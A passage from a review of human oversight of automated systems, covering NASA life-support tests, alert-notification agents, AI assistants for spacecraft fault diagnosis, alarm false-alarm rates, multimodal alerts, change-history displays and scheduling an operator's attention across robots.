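This arrangement greatly reduced the time people spent watching the system, but a problem could go unnoticed for hours. If the Prime checked at 8 a.m., noon, 4 p.m. and 8 p.m., a fault at a random moment would go unseen for four hours on average, and one just after the last check would go unseen for 12. These delays were tolerable because no crew depended on the water and the software could shut down equipment by itself. For example, if the pressure in a microbe tube rose too high, the software stopped that tube's pumps and issued a warning. The 98.75% figure is good evidence that the software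 was reliable, but it doesn't measure how quickly people found the problems the software couldn't solve.

The work left for people in the two tests was much like the arbitrary collection of tasks that Bainbridge had described:

- calibrating sensors, and judging when they needed it
- starting the incineration software and reconnecting its data each time
- copying data logs to a central computer three times a week
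- adjusting the control strategies, because nobody had run such biological systems for so long before

Less predictable problems included computer failures, network trouble and data collection faults. Microbes clogged the water processor, and some of the wheat died after nutrients leached away. In the crewed test, the team found that a flow controller's signals were reversed, so a 1 meant no flow. They wrote a procedure to work around the mistake instead of reinstalling the part.

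Faults in computers and networks are particularly hard for a supervisor in an office to notice, because they can block the warning that should report them. A remote display therefore needs to make it obvious when its data have stopped arriving.

### Taking over part of the system

Some of this work was unsafe to do while the software ran as normal. For instance, an oxygen sensor gives high readings while an engineer calibrates it. If the software acted on those readings, it would remove oxygen from the chamber until the level was too low. But switching off the whole control system for each calibration would leave everything else without automatic control.

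The Johnson engineers used adjustable autonomy, which lets a system change how much it does by itself while it is running. Dorais and colleagues explain that a person could take over from any tier of the gas-transfer software. An engineer could choose the overall strategy and leave the steps to the sequencer, or rearrange the gas flow by hand for a while and then return control to the software. The engineer could also suspend anything from a single procedure to a subsystem. When people entered the plant chamber, for example, the software had to stop injecting carbon dioxide.

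The software continued to monitor the equipment during manual control, so it could warn people of dangerous conditions, including any they had caused themselves. Monitoring also kept the software's record of the equipment up to date, so that it did not resume control with wrong information about which valves were open. Schreckenghost and colleagues describe adjusting autonomy in this way as limiting the software's actions without limiting its monitoring.

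Monitoring was especially important when manual work required suspending a safety measure. *Augmenting Automated Control Software to Interact with Multiple Humans* (Martin, Schreckenghost and Bonasso, 2004) describes how microbes gradually thickened on the walls of the water processor's tubes. The software loosened them with bursts of air, but this only partly worked, so eventually a person had to do it. The job could push the pressure outside its normal range and trigger automatic shutdowns, so the software suspended those shutdowns before the work began, leaving the equipment with less protection than usual until the job was finished.

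Two people could also interfere with each other. A later addition to the software gave one person at a time permission to work on each subsystem, or on the whole water system if a job affected several parts. It then set the necessary pumps and valves and had the person confirm any manual steps, because most hand-operated parts had no sensors. The rule was stricter than necessary, since some jobs on the same subsystem would not have conflicted. It was also easy to get around, because anyone could walk up and turn off a pump. The designers were reluctant to lock people out completely, since someone might need to act in an emergency. They were working on an override that would notify everyone affected.

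### Sending notices to the right person

An engineer with another job to do needs to know when to stop and look at the life-support system. The Johnson team built the Distributed Collaboration and Interaction (DCI) environment to alert engineers at those times, and used it in a test of the last stage of the water system that ran from January 2004 to January 2005.

DCI gave each engineer a personal software agent called Ariel. *Helping Humans*, by Martin, Schreckenghost and colleagues, describes how the agents divided notices among three roles. The Prime dealt with problems first, the Backup took over if the Prime could not respond, and the Coordinator oversaw them both. If the equipment failed, the Prime's agent displayed a prominent notice, while the Backup's agent only logged the event. If the Prime did not accept the repair task in time, the planner gave it to the Backup, and the Backup's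 agent alerted that engineer.

Each agent followed rules that described which events mattered to someone in a given role and specified how soon to deliver a notice, how strongly to draw attention to it, and whether to use the screen, email or a pager. When engineers changed roles at the end of the week, their rules changed too. According to Schreckenghost, Martin and colleagues in *Supporting group interaction among humans and autonomous agents*, people could also set their own preferences, as long as these did not compromise the organisation's requirements.

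A notice alone doesn't give an on-call engineer the history of a problem, which a shuttle controller would have learned at handover. DCI therefore grouped related events into a summary called a situation. *Situation views* (Thronesbery and Schreckenghost, 2003) describes a display that gives a quick overview of the events around an anomaly, with details on demand. The display also reminds the engineer what each event means and what values to expect.

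On 17 November 2004, for example, the last stage of the water system went into a safe state. The software stored a pattern for this event: the flow of air and water stops, the ultraviolet lamps go off, and then either the air flow or the water pressure drops. The display showed the pattern as a tree, with events that had occurred in black and the rest in grey. An engineer could open the last branch to see that the water pressure had dropped first, then plot the readings, which showed the air flow falling about seven minutes later.

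Such a display can save an engineer from reconstructing the sequence from separate logs, and it keeps evidence that no longer appears in the current readings. It also puts each reading in context, which Woods and colleagues consider the main difficulty in data overload. But experts had to define every pattern in advance, and the team kept adding and correcting definitions throughout the year. For a new kind of fault, an engineer might see only a list of separate events.

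### Pagers and missed notices

Schreckenghost, Martin and colleagues report in *Distributed Operations among Human-Agent Teams for Testing Crew Water Recovery Systems* that the first anomaly in the DCI test came at about 5:30 a.m., when the system lost communication. The team had one pager, which they passed to whoever was Prime, and its battery had failed, so neither the Prime nor the Backup learned of the problem until they got to work and logged in.

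The team concluded that every role needed a pager, and began sending critical notices through more than one channel. But people who had no other use for a pager forgot to carry it, charge it or turn it on, which delayed some anomaly notices by up to ten hours. The engineers had also come to depend on automatic paging when they could have telephoned a colleague.

Before DCI, the Prime tried to check the system every four hours during the day. With DCI, the engineers relied on notices instead of these checks. Notices that arrived immediately were a great improvement, but if a notice went to a dead pager, a fault could go unattended for longer than under the old daytime routine. Keeping one or two checks a day would have taken little effort and limited the delay.

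Anyone alerted to a problem also had to get to the equipment. Travel to the laboratory took up to half the time required for some repairs. An astronaut would have a much shorter journey but might be asleep or outside the spacecraft.

The evidence that DCI helped comes mainly from its use. Schreckenghost and colleagues report that after a year the engineers relied on it to detect problems and stay aware of the test. From June 2004, the team restarted it every 11 days on average, usually in less than ten minutes. The engineers therefore probably found DCI useful, but people can rely on an aid that sometimes misleads them, as participants in the AutoCAMS experiments did. The year-long test had no comparison group working without DCI, so it can't show whether the notices and situation views reduced the number of missed anomalies.

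Researchers could test this by staging faults in a simulated water system. One group of engineers would have only the ordinary displays, a second would also have the notices, and a third would have the displays, the notices and the situation views. Researchers could then measure how many faults each group missed and how long diagnosis took. Some of the faults should fall outside the stored patterns, because the software is least prepared for those.

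### Assistants for diagnosing spacecraft faults

Researchers have run tests with and without help from a newer assistant, Daphne-AT. It monitors a spacecraft's life-support readings, alerts the crew when one goes out of range, suggests causes and provides a repair procedure.

Josan, Dutta and Abbott (2024) gave 12 people two sessions, each with five anomalies to detect, diagnose and resolve. In the session with Daphne-AT, participants resolved more anomalies in less time and reported a lower workload. Their overall self-rated situation awareness did not change significantly, but their ratings for understanding and for demands on their attention improved. The performance results are better evidence than these self-ratings.

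The participants were graduate students working in a virtual-reality copy of HERA, a habitat at Johnson where crews live through simulated missions. According to Texas A&M Engineering, researchers then tried Daphne-AT in HERA itself, with eight crews of four for 45 days each. These participants included engineers and pilots, and the assistant did not significantly change how long they took to resolve anomalies.

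Daniel Selva, who leads the project, suggests that differences in training and experience partly explain this, as the professionals had spent more time with the assistant and had resolved more anomalies. His explanation is plausible, since someone who has practised a repair may gain little from instructions. If so, Daphne-AT might still help an experienced crew with an unfamiliar fault, and a trial with mostly familiar faults would underestimate its value. So far, the better result has appeared with students in a laboratory but not in the trial with people more like astronauts.

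An average repair time also doesn't show what happens when the advice is wrong, which was the danger in AutoCAMS. An assistant that suggests several causes may prompt the crew to compare them, or the crew may just accept the first one listed.

### Trials with language models

Assistants based on language models can answer a much wider range of questions, but the trials with crews have been small. Vatavu and co-authors tested Harmony, which gives technical help when advice from Earth is late or unavailable, with seven people on simulated space missions, who rated their experience of using it. Knestel (2025) describes a crew member on the International Space Station asking an assistant called NealAI questions while operating robots remotely, and notes that there is little published work on such assistants in space. These trials can show whether people can work with an assistant and like doing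 so. The crew's ratings are weak evidence that it would help in an emergency, because a person can like an assistant's answers without diagnosing faults any better.

In *A Computational Framework for Cross-Domain Mission Design and Onboard Cognitive Decision Support* (2026), other researchers tested three language models without a crew. Each model chose responses to ten spacecraft anomalies from fixed lists of options, six times per anomaly, for 180 answers in all. The researchers expected the models to agree more when a mission needed more autonomy, but the correlation was only 0.14, and with ten anomalies it could easily have arisen by chance. Agreement would be weak evidence of safety in any case, because models can make the same mistake. The researchers also described each anomaly to the models, so the models did not have to notice that something was wrong.

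SpaceHMchat, an assistant for managing satellites' power systems, performed very well on the narrower job of recognising the system's operating condition. *Empowering All-in-Loop Health Management of Spacecraft Power System in the Mega-Constellation Era* (2026) reports that, across 50 test tasks, all 350 steps of its reasoning were correct and it took no more than three seconds to recognise a condition. However, 50 correct tasks are too few to rule out an error rate of several per cent.

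*AMADEE-24 Science Series Staying Alive* (2024) describes a more informative comparison, which the Austrian Space Forum designed for a simulated Mars mission. Crew members perform a task with no support, with an AI chatbot, with human support after a ten-minute delay, or with both. Researchers can then separate the benefit of the chatbot from that of human advice, and see whether the chatbot adds anything when people on Earth can still help.

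*Toward Evidence-Driven Human-Agent-Robot Teaming for Earth-Independent Anomaly Triage* (2026) describes a software prototype from October 2026 that takes a different approach to uncertain diagnoses. The software identifies what evidence is missing, directs a crew member or robot to collect it, and then revises its explanation. The crew must authorise any response. During the 2015 ammonia alarm, a robot directed this way could have sampled the air in the evacuated part of the station, giving controllers an independent reading without sending anyone back in. The researchers have shown that the parts of the system work together but have not yet measured whether crews diagnose faults better with it. They plan to test it with missing, delayed and conflicting evidence, and suggest using a simulated Mars habitat to measure the crew's accuracy and workload.

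## Which alerts and displays help operators notice the right thing?

Crews and controllers usually start diagnosing a problem because an alarm has sounded, but when faults are rare, most alarms can be false. Suppose one check in 1,000 involves a fault, and a detector catches 99% of faults but also raises an alarm in 1% of checks where nothing is wrong. In 100,000 checks, it will catch 99 of the 100 faults and raise 999 false alarms, so only about 9% of its alarms will be real.

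If software checks 50 such streams once a minute, the operator gets about 30 false alarms and three real ones an hour. Under EEMUA 191, that rate is likely to be too demanding. An operator who took 30 seconds to deal with each alarm would spend more than a quarter of every hour on them, nearly all of it on false ones.

Catching the last 1% of faults would hardly change these proportions, because the false alarms come from the 999 checks in 1,000 where nothing is wrong. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would make about half of the alarms real. Better sensors or a second, independent reading could achieve that. Raising the threshold, the strength of evidence needed to trigger an alarm, is cheaper but causes more misses. If readings with and without a fault follow two bell curves of equal width, as engineers usually assume, a threshold high enough to cut false alarms by 90% would reduce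 the share of faults caught from 99% to 94%. The operator would get three false alarms an hour instead of 30, but the detector would miss a fault about every five and a half hours instead of every 33.

### How false alarms and misses change behaviour

Psychologists who study alarms distinguish compliance, which is responding when an alarm sounds, from reliance, which is continuing other work while it is silent. False alarms should reduce compliance, because operators learn to ignore an alarm that is often wrong. Misses should reduce reliance, because an operator who expects the detector to miss things has to keep checking the raw data.

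Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, tested both effects on student pilots. As a stand-in for flying, the pilots used a joystick to keep a cursor inside a target. A traffic display in the corner of the screen showed other aircraft, and an alert was meant to warn of any that would come within three miles. The pilots clicked on the aircraft they judged to be a threat. The alert was right 75% of the time for both groups of 12 pilots. In every 80 aircraft, it made ten false alarms and ten misses for one group, and 16 false alarms and four misses for the other, whose alert had a lower threshold.

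The pilots with more false alarms did better at both tasks. Their tracking error was 11% lower, probably because they could ignore the traffic display while the alert was silent. They were also much better at telling threats from harmless aircraft. Their score corresponds to about 95% correct judgements for someone with no bias towards either answer, compared with 83% for the other group. The cry-wolf effect was small. These pilots responded about a second later, and only in some conditions.

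Wickens and Colcombe could not fully explain the gain in accuracy. The slower responses may have contributed, since an aircraft's path becomes clearer with time. The two groups also had different people in them, so some of the gap may not be due to the alerts. Earlier experiments by Dixon, Wickens and others had given mixed results on whether a low alert threshold helps or harms an operator's other work, because the operator can spend less time watching but is interrupted more often.

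A control room should be careful about copying the low threshold. About half of the aircraft in the experiment were threats, so roughly 70% of the alerts were real even with the extra false alarms, compared with 9% in the example with 50 streams. Wickens and Colcombe warn that the cry-wolf effect may be much stronger when real events are very rare, and note that well over half of the alarms in some air traffic control systems may be false.

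An operator who distrusts an alarm can ignore it or check it. Schuler (2024), in *Navigating Imperfect Automation*, pooled earlier experiments and found that people checked more when the automation was less accurate. The larger the share of alarms that were real, the more often people acted on one without checking (a regression coefficient of 0.74). The more reliably silence meant that nothing was wrong, the more often they accepted it without checking (0.89). Some of the delay that researchers attribute to crying wolf may therefore be time spent checking, which is sensible if a check is quick.

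### How reliable must an alert be?

If an alert is correct less than about 75% of the time, people may do worse with it than they would by ignoring it, because they continue to depend on it. Wickens and Colcombe cite research for this threshold, including a synthesis by Wickens and Dixon.

A control room can't apply that figure directly, because the percentage correct means little when faults are rare. In the example above, a detector that never sounded would be right in 99.9% of checks. The detector that produces 30 false alarms an hour is right in 99% of checks, far above the threshold. A manager choosing a detector would learn more from the share of its alarms that are real and the share of faults it misses.

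The students whom AFIRA misled depended on an aid too much, but people can also depend too little on a reliable one. In *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection*, participants made yes-or-no judgements with an aid that gave its own answer and an estimate of how certain that answer was. The aid would be right about 93% of the time if both answers were equally likely. But people who used it performed poorly, close to the least efficient of the models the researchers compared them with. Pairs of people combined their judgements considerably better.

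### Judging an alert without stopping work

A plain alarm creates a paradox, which Sarter describes in *Graded and Multimodal Interruption Cueing* (2005). Operators have to interrupt their work to find out whether the alarm was worth interrupting it for. The way out is preattentive reference, the judgement from the edge of attention that shuttle controllers made about their voice loops. In 1995, Woods set out three criteria for signals that support it:

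- The operator can pick up the signal while doing other work.
- The signal carries some information about what has happened and how much it matters.
- The operator can evaluate that information without focusing on it.

A flashing light usually meets only the first criterion. A text message can meet the second, but the operator has to stop and read it.

Sarter also lists ways that airline pilots mishandle interruptions, drawn from Latorella's research. A pilot may miss the signal, misjudge its importance, or immediately leave the current task for something that could have waited. A louder alarm helps prevent the first mistake but probably makes the last more common.

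Ho, Sarter and others tested whether more informative signals help. They gave 48 people a visually demanding air traffic control task and interrupted it with other tasks. One group was not told how urgent a waiting task was or whether it involved looking, listening or touch. A second group could ask for this information, and a third received it automatically. The third group did better at air traffic control, which is good evidence for the second of Woods's criteria. The design did not meet the third criterion, because the information appeared on the screen and participants had to look away from the traffic to read it.

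### Likelihood and graded alerts

A likelihood alert shows how probable a fault is, for example by marking it as possible, probable or certain. Sorkin and colleagues proposed the idea in 1988. In their experiment, the alerts did not improve people's performance on a tracking task they were doing at the same time, but when the tracking was hard, people responded better to the events the alerts signalled.

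Wickens and Colcombe hoped that likelihood alerts would also make a low threshold less disruptive, since a pilot could finish something important before dealing with a doubtful warning. Each pilot used both a plain alert and a likelihood alert, which added a middle level that turned the display's border amber or gave the spoken warning "traffic traffic". The middle level brought no general benefit. It made tracking about 7% worse in the group with fewer false alarms and, in the group with more, reduced accuracy when tracking was hard. It also did not significantly change the effect of the threshold on tracking, so there was no sign that it offset the extra interruptions. The slower responses at the low threshold appeared mainly with the likelihood alerts, although that result was only marginally significant.

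The number of alerts may explain this result. In the first group, the plain alert sounded for 46 of 80 aircraft, while the likelihood alert gave 37 full warnings and 21 doubtful ones, about a quarter more. Roughly half of the doubtful warnings were correct, but half of all the aircraft warranted a warning, so the amber border gave pilots almost no information. If only one check in 1,000 involved a fault, a warning that was correct half the time would be very informative. The experiment is therefore good evidence that adding a warning level can do harm, but weaker evidence against likelihood alerts in control rooms where faults are rare.

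Operators could learn in advance how often each kind of alarm is right. In Schuler's experiments, people who had this information adjusted their behaviour only slightly faster than people who learned it from experience. The benefit might be larger in a real control room, where an operator could take months to see enough faults to learn the rate.

A graded alert grows stronger as a situation becomes more urgent. In a 2004 driving simulation by Lee and colleagues, which Sarter summarises, graded collision warnings gave drivers a larger safety margin than ungraded ones. Drivers also trusted the graded warnings more and responded inappropriately to unnecessary alarms less often. They were no more annoyed, even though they received more alerts. These results are more encouraging than the pilots' results, perhaps because a driver can see the car ahead and immediately judge whether a mild warning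 makes sense. An operator who gets a mild warning about a pump may have to open another display to check it.

Grading also helps when the operator has put off an alert. If the tank is still filling ten minutes later, a graded alarm can grow stronger, while a plain one would sound the same.

### Sound

Operators can hear an alert wherever they are looking. In the first group of pilots, spoken alerts led to much more accurate judgements than visual ones (2.14 against 1.37 on a standard measure of sensitivity, or about 86% against 75% correct for someone with no bias towards either answer). Tracking was no worse with spoken alerts. The visual alert lit up the whole border of the traffic display, and pilots could see it without moving their eyes, so the advantage of sound did not come from saving them a glance. Multiple resource theory predicts this result.

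The advantage of sound almost disappeared in the group with more false alarms. These pilots' accuracy rose only from 3.34 to 3.41 with sound, and their tracking error was about 5% higher. Wickens and Colcombe think the frequent sounds distracted the pilots from flying. With only 12 pilots, both differences could be due to chance. Still, the possible distraction is a reason to keep sound for a few important alerts in a control room with 30 false alarms an hour.

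Speech can tell operators what has happened as well as alert them, which should help with the second of Woods's criteria. However, Stanton and Baber found in *Comparing Verbal Media for Alarm Handling* that people responded more slowly to spoken alarms than to written ones, though they then handled the fault about as well. Listeners have to wait for the sentence to end, and they can't go back to a part they missed unless the system repeats it. Spoken alarms would also compete with the voice loops in a mission control room.

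### Touch

Few control rooms send signals through touch, so a vibration on the wrist has few others to compete with. Sarter's *Multimodal Communication In Support of Coordinative Functions in Human-Machine Teams* reviews two experiments in which instructor pilots flew a simulated airliner whose automation sometimes changed mode without a command. Pilots often overlook such changes on the usual display. When the mode changed in the experiments, some pilots felt a vibration on the wrist and others saw a more conspicuous signal at the edge of their vision.

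Vibrations and visual signals both helped pilots notice the changes, without harming their flying or their detection of other events. Vibrations worked better, especially under high workload, when pilots noticed nearly all of them but missed many of the visual signals. In a later experiment, signals at the edge of vision were much less effective against a moving background of similar colours, so a wall of live video would be a poor place for them.

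The signals also showed which of two kinds of mode change had occurred, using the side of the wrist for touch and colour for visual signals. Pilots misread seven of 168 changes signalled by touch (4%) and one of 576 signalled visually (0.2%). The visual rate understates misreading, because the 576 include changes that the pilots never noticed and so could not misread. Still, touch seems better for getting attention than for conveying meaning. A control room also needs far more than two meanings, and operators may not be able to tell 20 buzzes apart.

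Participants in Ho and Sarter's simulated battlefield exercise could choose how to send messages, and they preferred touch for critical events and text for anything that could wait. They said they were least likely to miss a vibration, partly because vibrations were rare. If so, touch would be less useful in a control room that used it for every alert.

In a more recent study at Cranfield University in England, Wang, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring*, used a vest with 40 small vibrating motors. Eighteen participants monitored a simulated self-driving car or drone as up to three other vehicles converged on it. They had camera views on three large screens, the vest with the screens switched off, or both. The position of each vibration indicated the direction of a hazard. After each trial, participants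 rated their own situation awareness, with these average scores:

| | Screens only | Vest only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 21.3 | 23.7 | 25.5 |
| Drone | 16.0 | 21.5 | 21.5 |

Compared with screens alone, the vest alone raised self-rated awareness by 0.77 standard deviations, and the vest and screens together raised it by 0.80, both fairly large effects. Workload ratings did not change significantly. Wang and colleagues conclude that touch alone is enough for hazard awareness.

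The evidence doesn't support that conclusion, because the study measured how aware people felt, not how many hazards they missed. Participants reported the number, positions and order of the hazards after each trial, but the paper doesn't include how accurate those reports were. Self-ratings have their usual weakness, and this score also rises when a task feels less demanding, because the formula subtracts ratings of demand. The vest and screens together significantly improved participants' ratings of how well they understood the situation, but the vest alone did not.

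The comparison also favoured the vest, because the simulation supplied it with the location of every hazard, while people with only the screens had to find the hazards themselves. Arrows on the screen might have helped just as much. A sound announced the start of the danger in every trial, so participants never had to notice on their own that something was wrong. An experiment that added arrows, removed the sound and counted missed hazards would be a much better test of touch.

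### Catching up after an interruption

After dealing with one alert, an operator has to find out what else happened in the meantime. Most displays don't help much because they show only the current situation, as Smallman and St. John point out in *Improving Recovery from Multi-task Interruptions Using an Intelligent Change Awareness Tool*. To spot a change, the operator has to remember what the display looked like before.

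People are bad at noticing important changes. St. John and Smallman (2006) report in *Getting Back Up to Speed* that participants without any aid missed up to 48% of the important changes that occurred during interruptions of 30 seconds or two minutes, and 30% of those that occurred while they were watching.

The figures come from an experiment in *Recovery from Interruptions to a Dynamic Monitoring Task* (St. John, Smallman and Manes, 2005). Thirty-five people watched a map of about 50 aircraft around a ship and reported changes such as an aircraft speeding up, descending or coming within a certain distance. Each 15-minute session contained about 36 important changes and five interruptions, during which the screen went blank. Each participant used one of five displays.

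| Display | How it worked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Map only | Showed the current situation | Many misses |
| Replay | Replayed the missed period at 20 times normal speed | As many misses, and slower than the map alone for the harder changes |
| Replay with markers | Marked changed aircraft during the replay | Fewer misses than the map alone |
| Markers on the map | Marked changed aircraft until the participant reported the change | Few misses, but the most errors about what had changed |
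| Change-history table | Listed the time, aircraft and nature of each change | No misses, the fewest errors and the fastest responses |

Participants who had the table as well as the map responded 57% faster than those with only the map. Selecting a row circled the aircraft on the map, so they didn't have to search for it. The markers showed where to look but not what had happened, so people often guessed.

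Replay failed even though a two-minute gap took only six seconds to watch. People are poor at spotting changes in real time, and speeding up the picture doesn't make them better. Participants still used the plain replay more than 30 times a session, and did not use it less as they gained experience, so operators' liking for a display is weak evidence that it works.

This experiment was close to an ideal test for the table. St. John and colleagues had developed the table themselves, it listed the important changes without mistakes, and participants' only task was to report those changes.

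*Supporting dynamic change detection* describes a harder test of the same idea. Fifty-one students defended a simulated ship by classifying aircraft, deciding which were most urgent and firing missiles, while also watching for harmless aircraft that became hostile. About half had a change-history table. Students with the table missed 14.9% of the critical changes, compared with 13.2% for those without it, a difference that could easily be chance. But those with the table rated their mental load higher (7.2 against 6.3 out of 10), and hostile aircraft hit their ship significantly more often, an effect of 0.77 standard deviations.

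They looked at the table only about 2% of the time, but they were more likely than the others to look at a changed aircraft, or its entry in the table, without registering the change. This is similar to what happened with the students who opened a reading that contradicted AFIRA and did not take it in. The researchers think the extra information, and having to decide when to consult it, used up attention that participants could not spare.

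The table's design may also have contributed, because it listed all 33 changes in a four-minute session, only eight of them critical, and made no sound when a new one arrived. But the same table worked well in an experiment with 39 students whose only task was to detect critical changes. With the table, they missed far fewer (an effect of 1.6 standard deviations), responded faster and reported less workload. A cluttered table can therefore still help someone who has time to read it, but a busy operator probably needs a much shorter list.

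St. John and Smallman suggest that the best design depends on what the operator is doing. During normal monitoring, a list at the side of the screen keeps the map clear, and the operator can open an item when there is time. An operator who has just returned from an interruption mainly needs to catch up, so more clutter is acceptable. In their experiment with a simulated mission, people caught up better when new messages appeared directly on the map and older ones stayed hidden until someone asked for them.

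The situation views that the Johnson engineers used for life support go a step further by grouping related changes under one anomaly.

### Showing relationships and trends

A change-history table lists events separately, but many faults show up only when several readings are compared. Suppose a tank receives 50 litres of water a minute and releases 47. Both flows may be within their normal limits, so neither sets off an alarm. A display of the difference would show that the tank is gaining three litres a minute. If it has room for another 90 litres, it will overflow in half an hour. The inquiry into the Milford Haven explosion recommended displaying this kind of summary.

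A similar display can reveal a fault that automatic control hides, a problem that concerned Bainbridge. If a cabin stays at 21 degrees while its cooling valve opens from 40% to 90% over a day, a display of temperature alone shows nothing wrong. A graph of both temperature and valve position shows that the valve has to open much further to hold the same temperature, so the operator can investigate before it is fully open.

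Trends also give earlier warning than fixed limits. A pump at 70 degrees that is warming by two degrees a minute will reach its 80-degree limit in five minutes, but an alarm set at that limit won't sound until then. Woods and colleagues favour displays built around relationships, events and contrasts, because these supply some of the context that operators would otherwise have to remember.

These displays can also mislead. If each flow meter on the tank may be wrong by 2%, the true difference could be anything from about one litre a minute to about five, and the tank could overflow in 18 minutes or in 85. When the difference between two large readings is small, even minor errors in the readings can change it a lot, so the display should show the uncertainty as well as the estimate. Alarms based on trends have the same problem, because brief noise in a reading can look like a rapid rise. Designers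 also have to choose in advance which relationships to show, and a fault that affects a different one may be no easier to see than before.

### The cost of highlighting

The simplest way to draw an operator's attention to an important item is to mark it on the existing display, but every mark competes for attention with the rest of the display. In an earlier experiment by Smallman and St. John, people took 29% longer to find critical changes when circles marked the changed aircraft than when they had the change-history table. The circles cluttered the map and did not show which change was most serious. Because that experiment compared two aids, it does not show that circles are worse than no aid. In the 2005 experiment, people with markers missed fewer changes than people without them.

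More seriously, highlighting can draw attention away from an anomaly that the software has not marked. In the air traffic simulation with 192 participants, many more people missed a conflict when the highlighting they relied on failed to mark it. *Supporting dynamic change detection* also cites work by Steelman, McCarley and Wickens, who found that people are worse at noticing alerts in places where alerts seldom appear, especially if the alerts are faint or far from where the person is looking. An operator who has learned to expect a red circle around each problem has good reason to expect few problems elsewhere on the map.

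Software can also highlight important items by fading those that seem unimportant. St. John, Smallman and others had a computer rate each aircraft's threat by simple rules and fade the less threatening ones. People defended their ship substantially better with this display. Fading adds no clutter, but it could make a mistake more serious, because an aircraft that the software wrongly rates as harmless becomes harder to see.

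Highlighting can still help overall. Suppose operators find 70% of anomalies without it, as people did in the 2005 experiment while they were watching. If the software marks 95% of anomalies, operators who find all of those and no others will do much better. If it marks only 60%, they must also find at least a quarter of the unmarked ones to do as well as they did without help.

The unmarked anomalies may matter more than their number suggests, since software is most likely to miss faults that its designers did not foresee. To measure how much highlighting causes operators to miss unmarked anomalies, a trial should include some and compare how often operators find them with the highlighting on and off.

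## Should software decide where the operator looks?

Highlighting still leaves the operator to choose what to deal with first. Software can make that choice instead, by ranking the systems that need help or presenting them one at a time. This is appealing because busy people often choose badly, but the software needs information about the consequences of each delay.

In the simplest version of the problem, several systems need help at once and the operator can help only one at a time. System i needs sᵢ seconds of help, and every second until that help ends costs cᵢ. If Tᵢ is the moment it ends, the best order is the one with the lowest

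total cost = Σ cᵢ × Tᵢ

That order follows from comparing two neighbours in the queue, where c is the loss for each second a system waits and s is the number of seconds of help it needs. Helping system 1 first delays system 2 by s₁ seconds, which causes a loss of c₂ × s₁. Helping system 2 first causes a loss of c₁ × s₂. System 1 should therefore go first if c₁ / s₁ is larger than c₂ / s₂. The operator should work through the queue from the highest c / s to the lowest.

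Suppose three delivery robots ask for help within moments of each other, in the order A, B, C. The costs are invented.

| Robot | Help needed | Cost per second | Cost per second of service |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, blocking a cycle lane | 60 seconds | 3 | 0.05 |
| B, waiting at a door | 10 seconds | 1 | 0.10 |
| C, stopped on a pedestrian crossing | 20 seconds | 4 | 0.20 |

First-come-first-served costs 60 × 3 + 70 × 1 + 90 × 4 = 610. Ranking by the last column gives the order C, B, A, which costs 20 × 4 + 30 × 1 + 90 × 3 = 380. Simpler rules come close. Taking the shortest job first costs 400, and taking the costliest robot first costs 410.

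The ranking depends on accurate costs. If robot A is also blocking a fire engine, its cost might be 20 instead of 3, and it should go first. Software with no information about the fire engine would put robot A last. A slow, unimportant job could also wait indefinitely if higher-ranked jobs keep arriving, unless its cost rises as it waits.

### Helping a robot before it gets stuck

When every delay is equally harmful, the best rule is to do the shortest job first. In the simulations in *Scheduling to Minimize Downtime in Human-Multirobot Supervisory Control* (2006), a scheduler based on this rule reduced the robots' total downtime and let one person manage more of them.

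Such rules cover only robots that already need help, but helping a robot just before a place where it often gets stuck may be more efficient. In *Scalable Operator Allocation for Multi-Robot Assistance*, Dahiya, Akbarzadeh and colleagues (2021) simulated delivery robots that each passed seven waypoints. At each waypoint, a robot had known chances of moving on and of getting stuck, and both changed if an operator helped. A stuck robot stayed stuck until an operator helped it.

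An exact solution soon becomes impractical as the number of robots grows. One robot has 15 possible states (working or stuck at each of seven waypoints, or finished), so ten robots have more than 500 billion combinations. Dahiya and colleagues instead treated the choice as a "restless bandit" problem. In a bandit problem, named after slot machines, a gambler with few coins must choose which machines to play. The problem is "restless" if the machines, like the robots, change even when left alone.

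This method scores each robot separately by supposing that every moment of help carries a fee. The robot is worth helping when the fee is low, but not when it is high enough. The robot's Whittle index is the fee at which helping it and leaving it alone are equally good, and the operators go to the robots with the highest indices.

In problems small enough to solve exactly, with up to four robots and two operators, the index kept costs within 1.13 times the minimum. For nine robots and three operators, it took about two millionths of a second to choose, compared with about a minute for a method that looked two steps ahead. The policy of helping only robots that were already stuck did worst, but it chose among them at random, and a sensible ranking would probably have narrowed the gap.

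No people took part in these simulations. The simulated operators were all equally good and always followed the software's directions, and the software always detected which robots were stuck. This last assumption excludes the unnoticed problems that caused most of the waiting in Cummings and Mitchell's experiment.

Other software learns from data which robot needs a person. Dahiya and colleagues describe one approach that uses recordings of an operator's choices and tries to imitate them. It could copy the operator's blind spots too. In *Fleet-DAgger* (2022), the robots are also learning, so choosing which one to help affects how efficiently the fleet learns.

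*IIFL* (2023) measures such systems by "return on human effort", the fleet's average performance relative to the human help it needed. This measure is useful for a company that wants to save labour. But unless performance includes the harm from rare failures, software could score well by asking for too little help.

### Queues with people in them

A real operator may not work as efficiently when software sets the order. In *Task Switching and Single vs. Multiple Alarms for Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots*, Lewis, Chien and colleagues had 30 people supervise eight simulated robots searching a building for victims. The robots developed four kinds of fault, some quicker to fix than others. In one session, participants saw a list of all current faults. In the other two, they saw one fault at a time, either in order of arrival or with the quickest repair first.

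People found about as many victims in every session. With the full list, they failed to mark 15 victims who had appeared on camera, compared with 13 when the quickest repair came first and 11 when faults came in order of arrival. The full list may have drawn their attention away from the video. But when faults came in order of arrival, they marked more victims where there were none, and after selecting a robot they took about 50% longer to mark a victim than they did with the full list.

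Lewis and colleagues find this result disappointing for directed attention, and suggest that people may switch tasks more easily when they choose the next task themselves. *Scheduling Operator Attention for Multi-Robot Control* (Chien, Lewis and Mehrotra, 2012) is more favourable about what appears to be the same experiment, because the quickest-first queue matched the best result on everything except missed victims. The queue seems to have done little harm, but it didn't bring the improvement that queueing theory predicted. One reason may be that it ranked faults only by repair time, when the participants' main job was to find victims.

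The quality of the alarms may matter more than their order. *Effects of Unreliable Automation in Scheduling Operator Attention for Multi-Robot Control* (Chien, Lewis and colleagues, 2012) compared the quickest-first queue with the full list when the automation was 90% or 50% reliable. People again did equally well with either display, but they fixed more of the faults when the automation was more reliable.

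### Guiding or dictating

In *Computing the Effects of Operator Attention Allocation in Human Control of Multiple Robots*, Crandall, Cummings and colleagues (2011) calculated where operators should direct their attention, then tested whether following the calculation helped.

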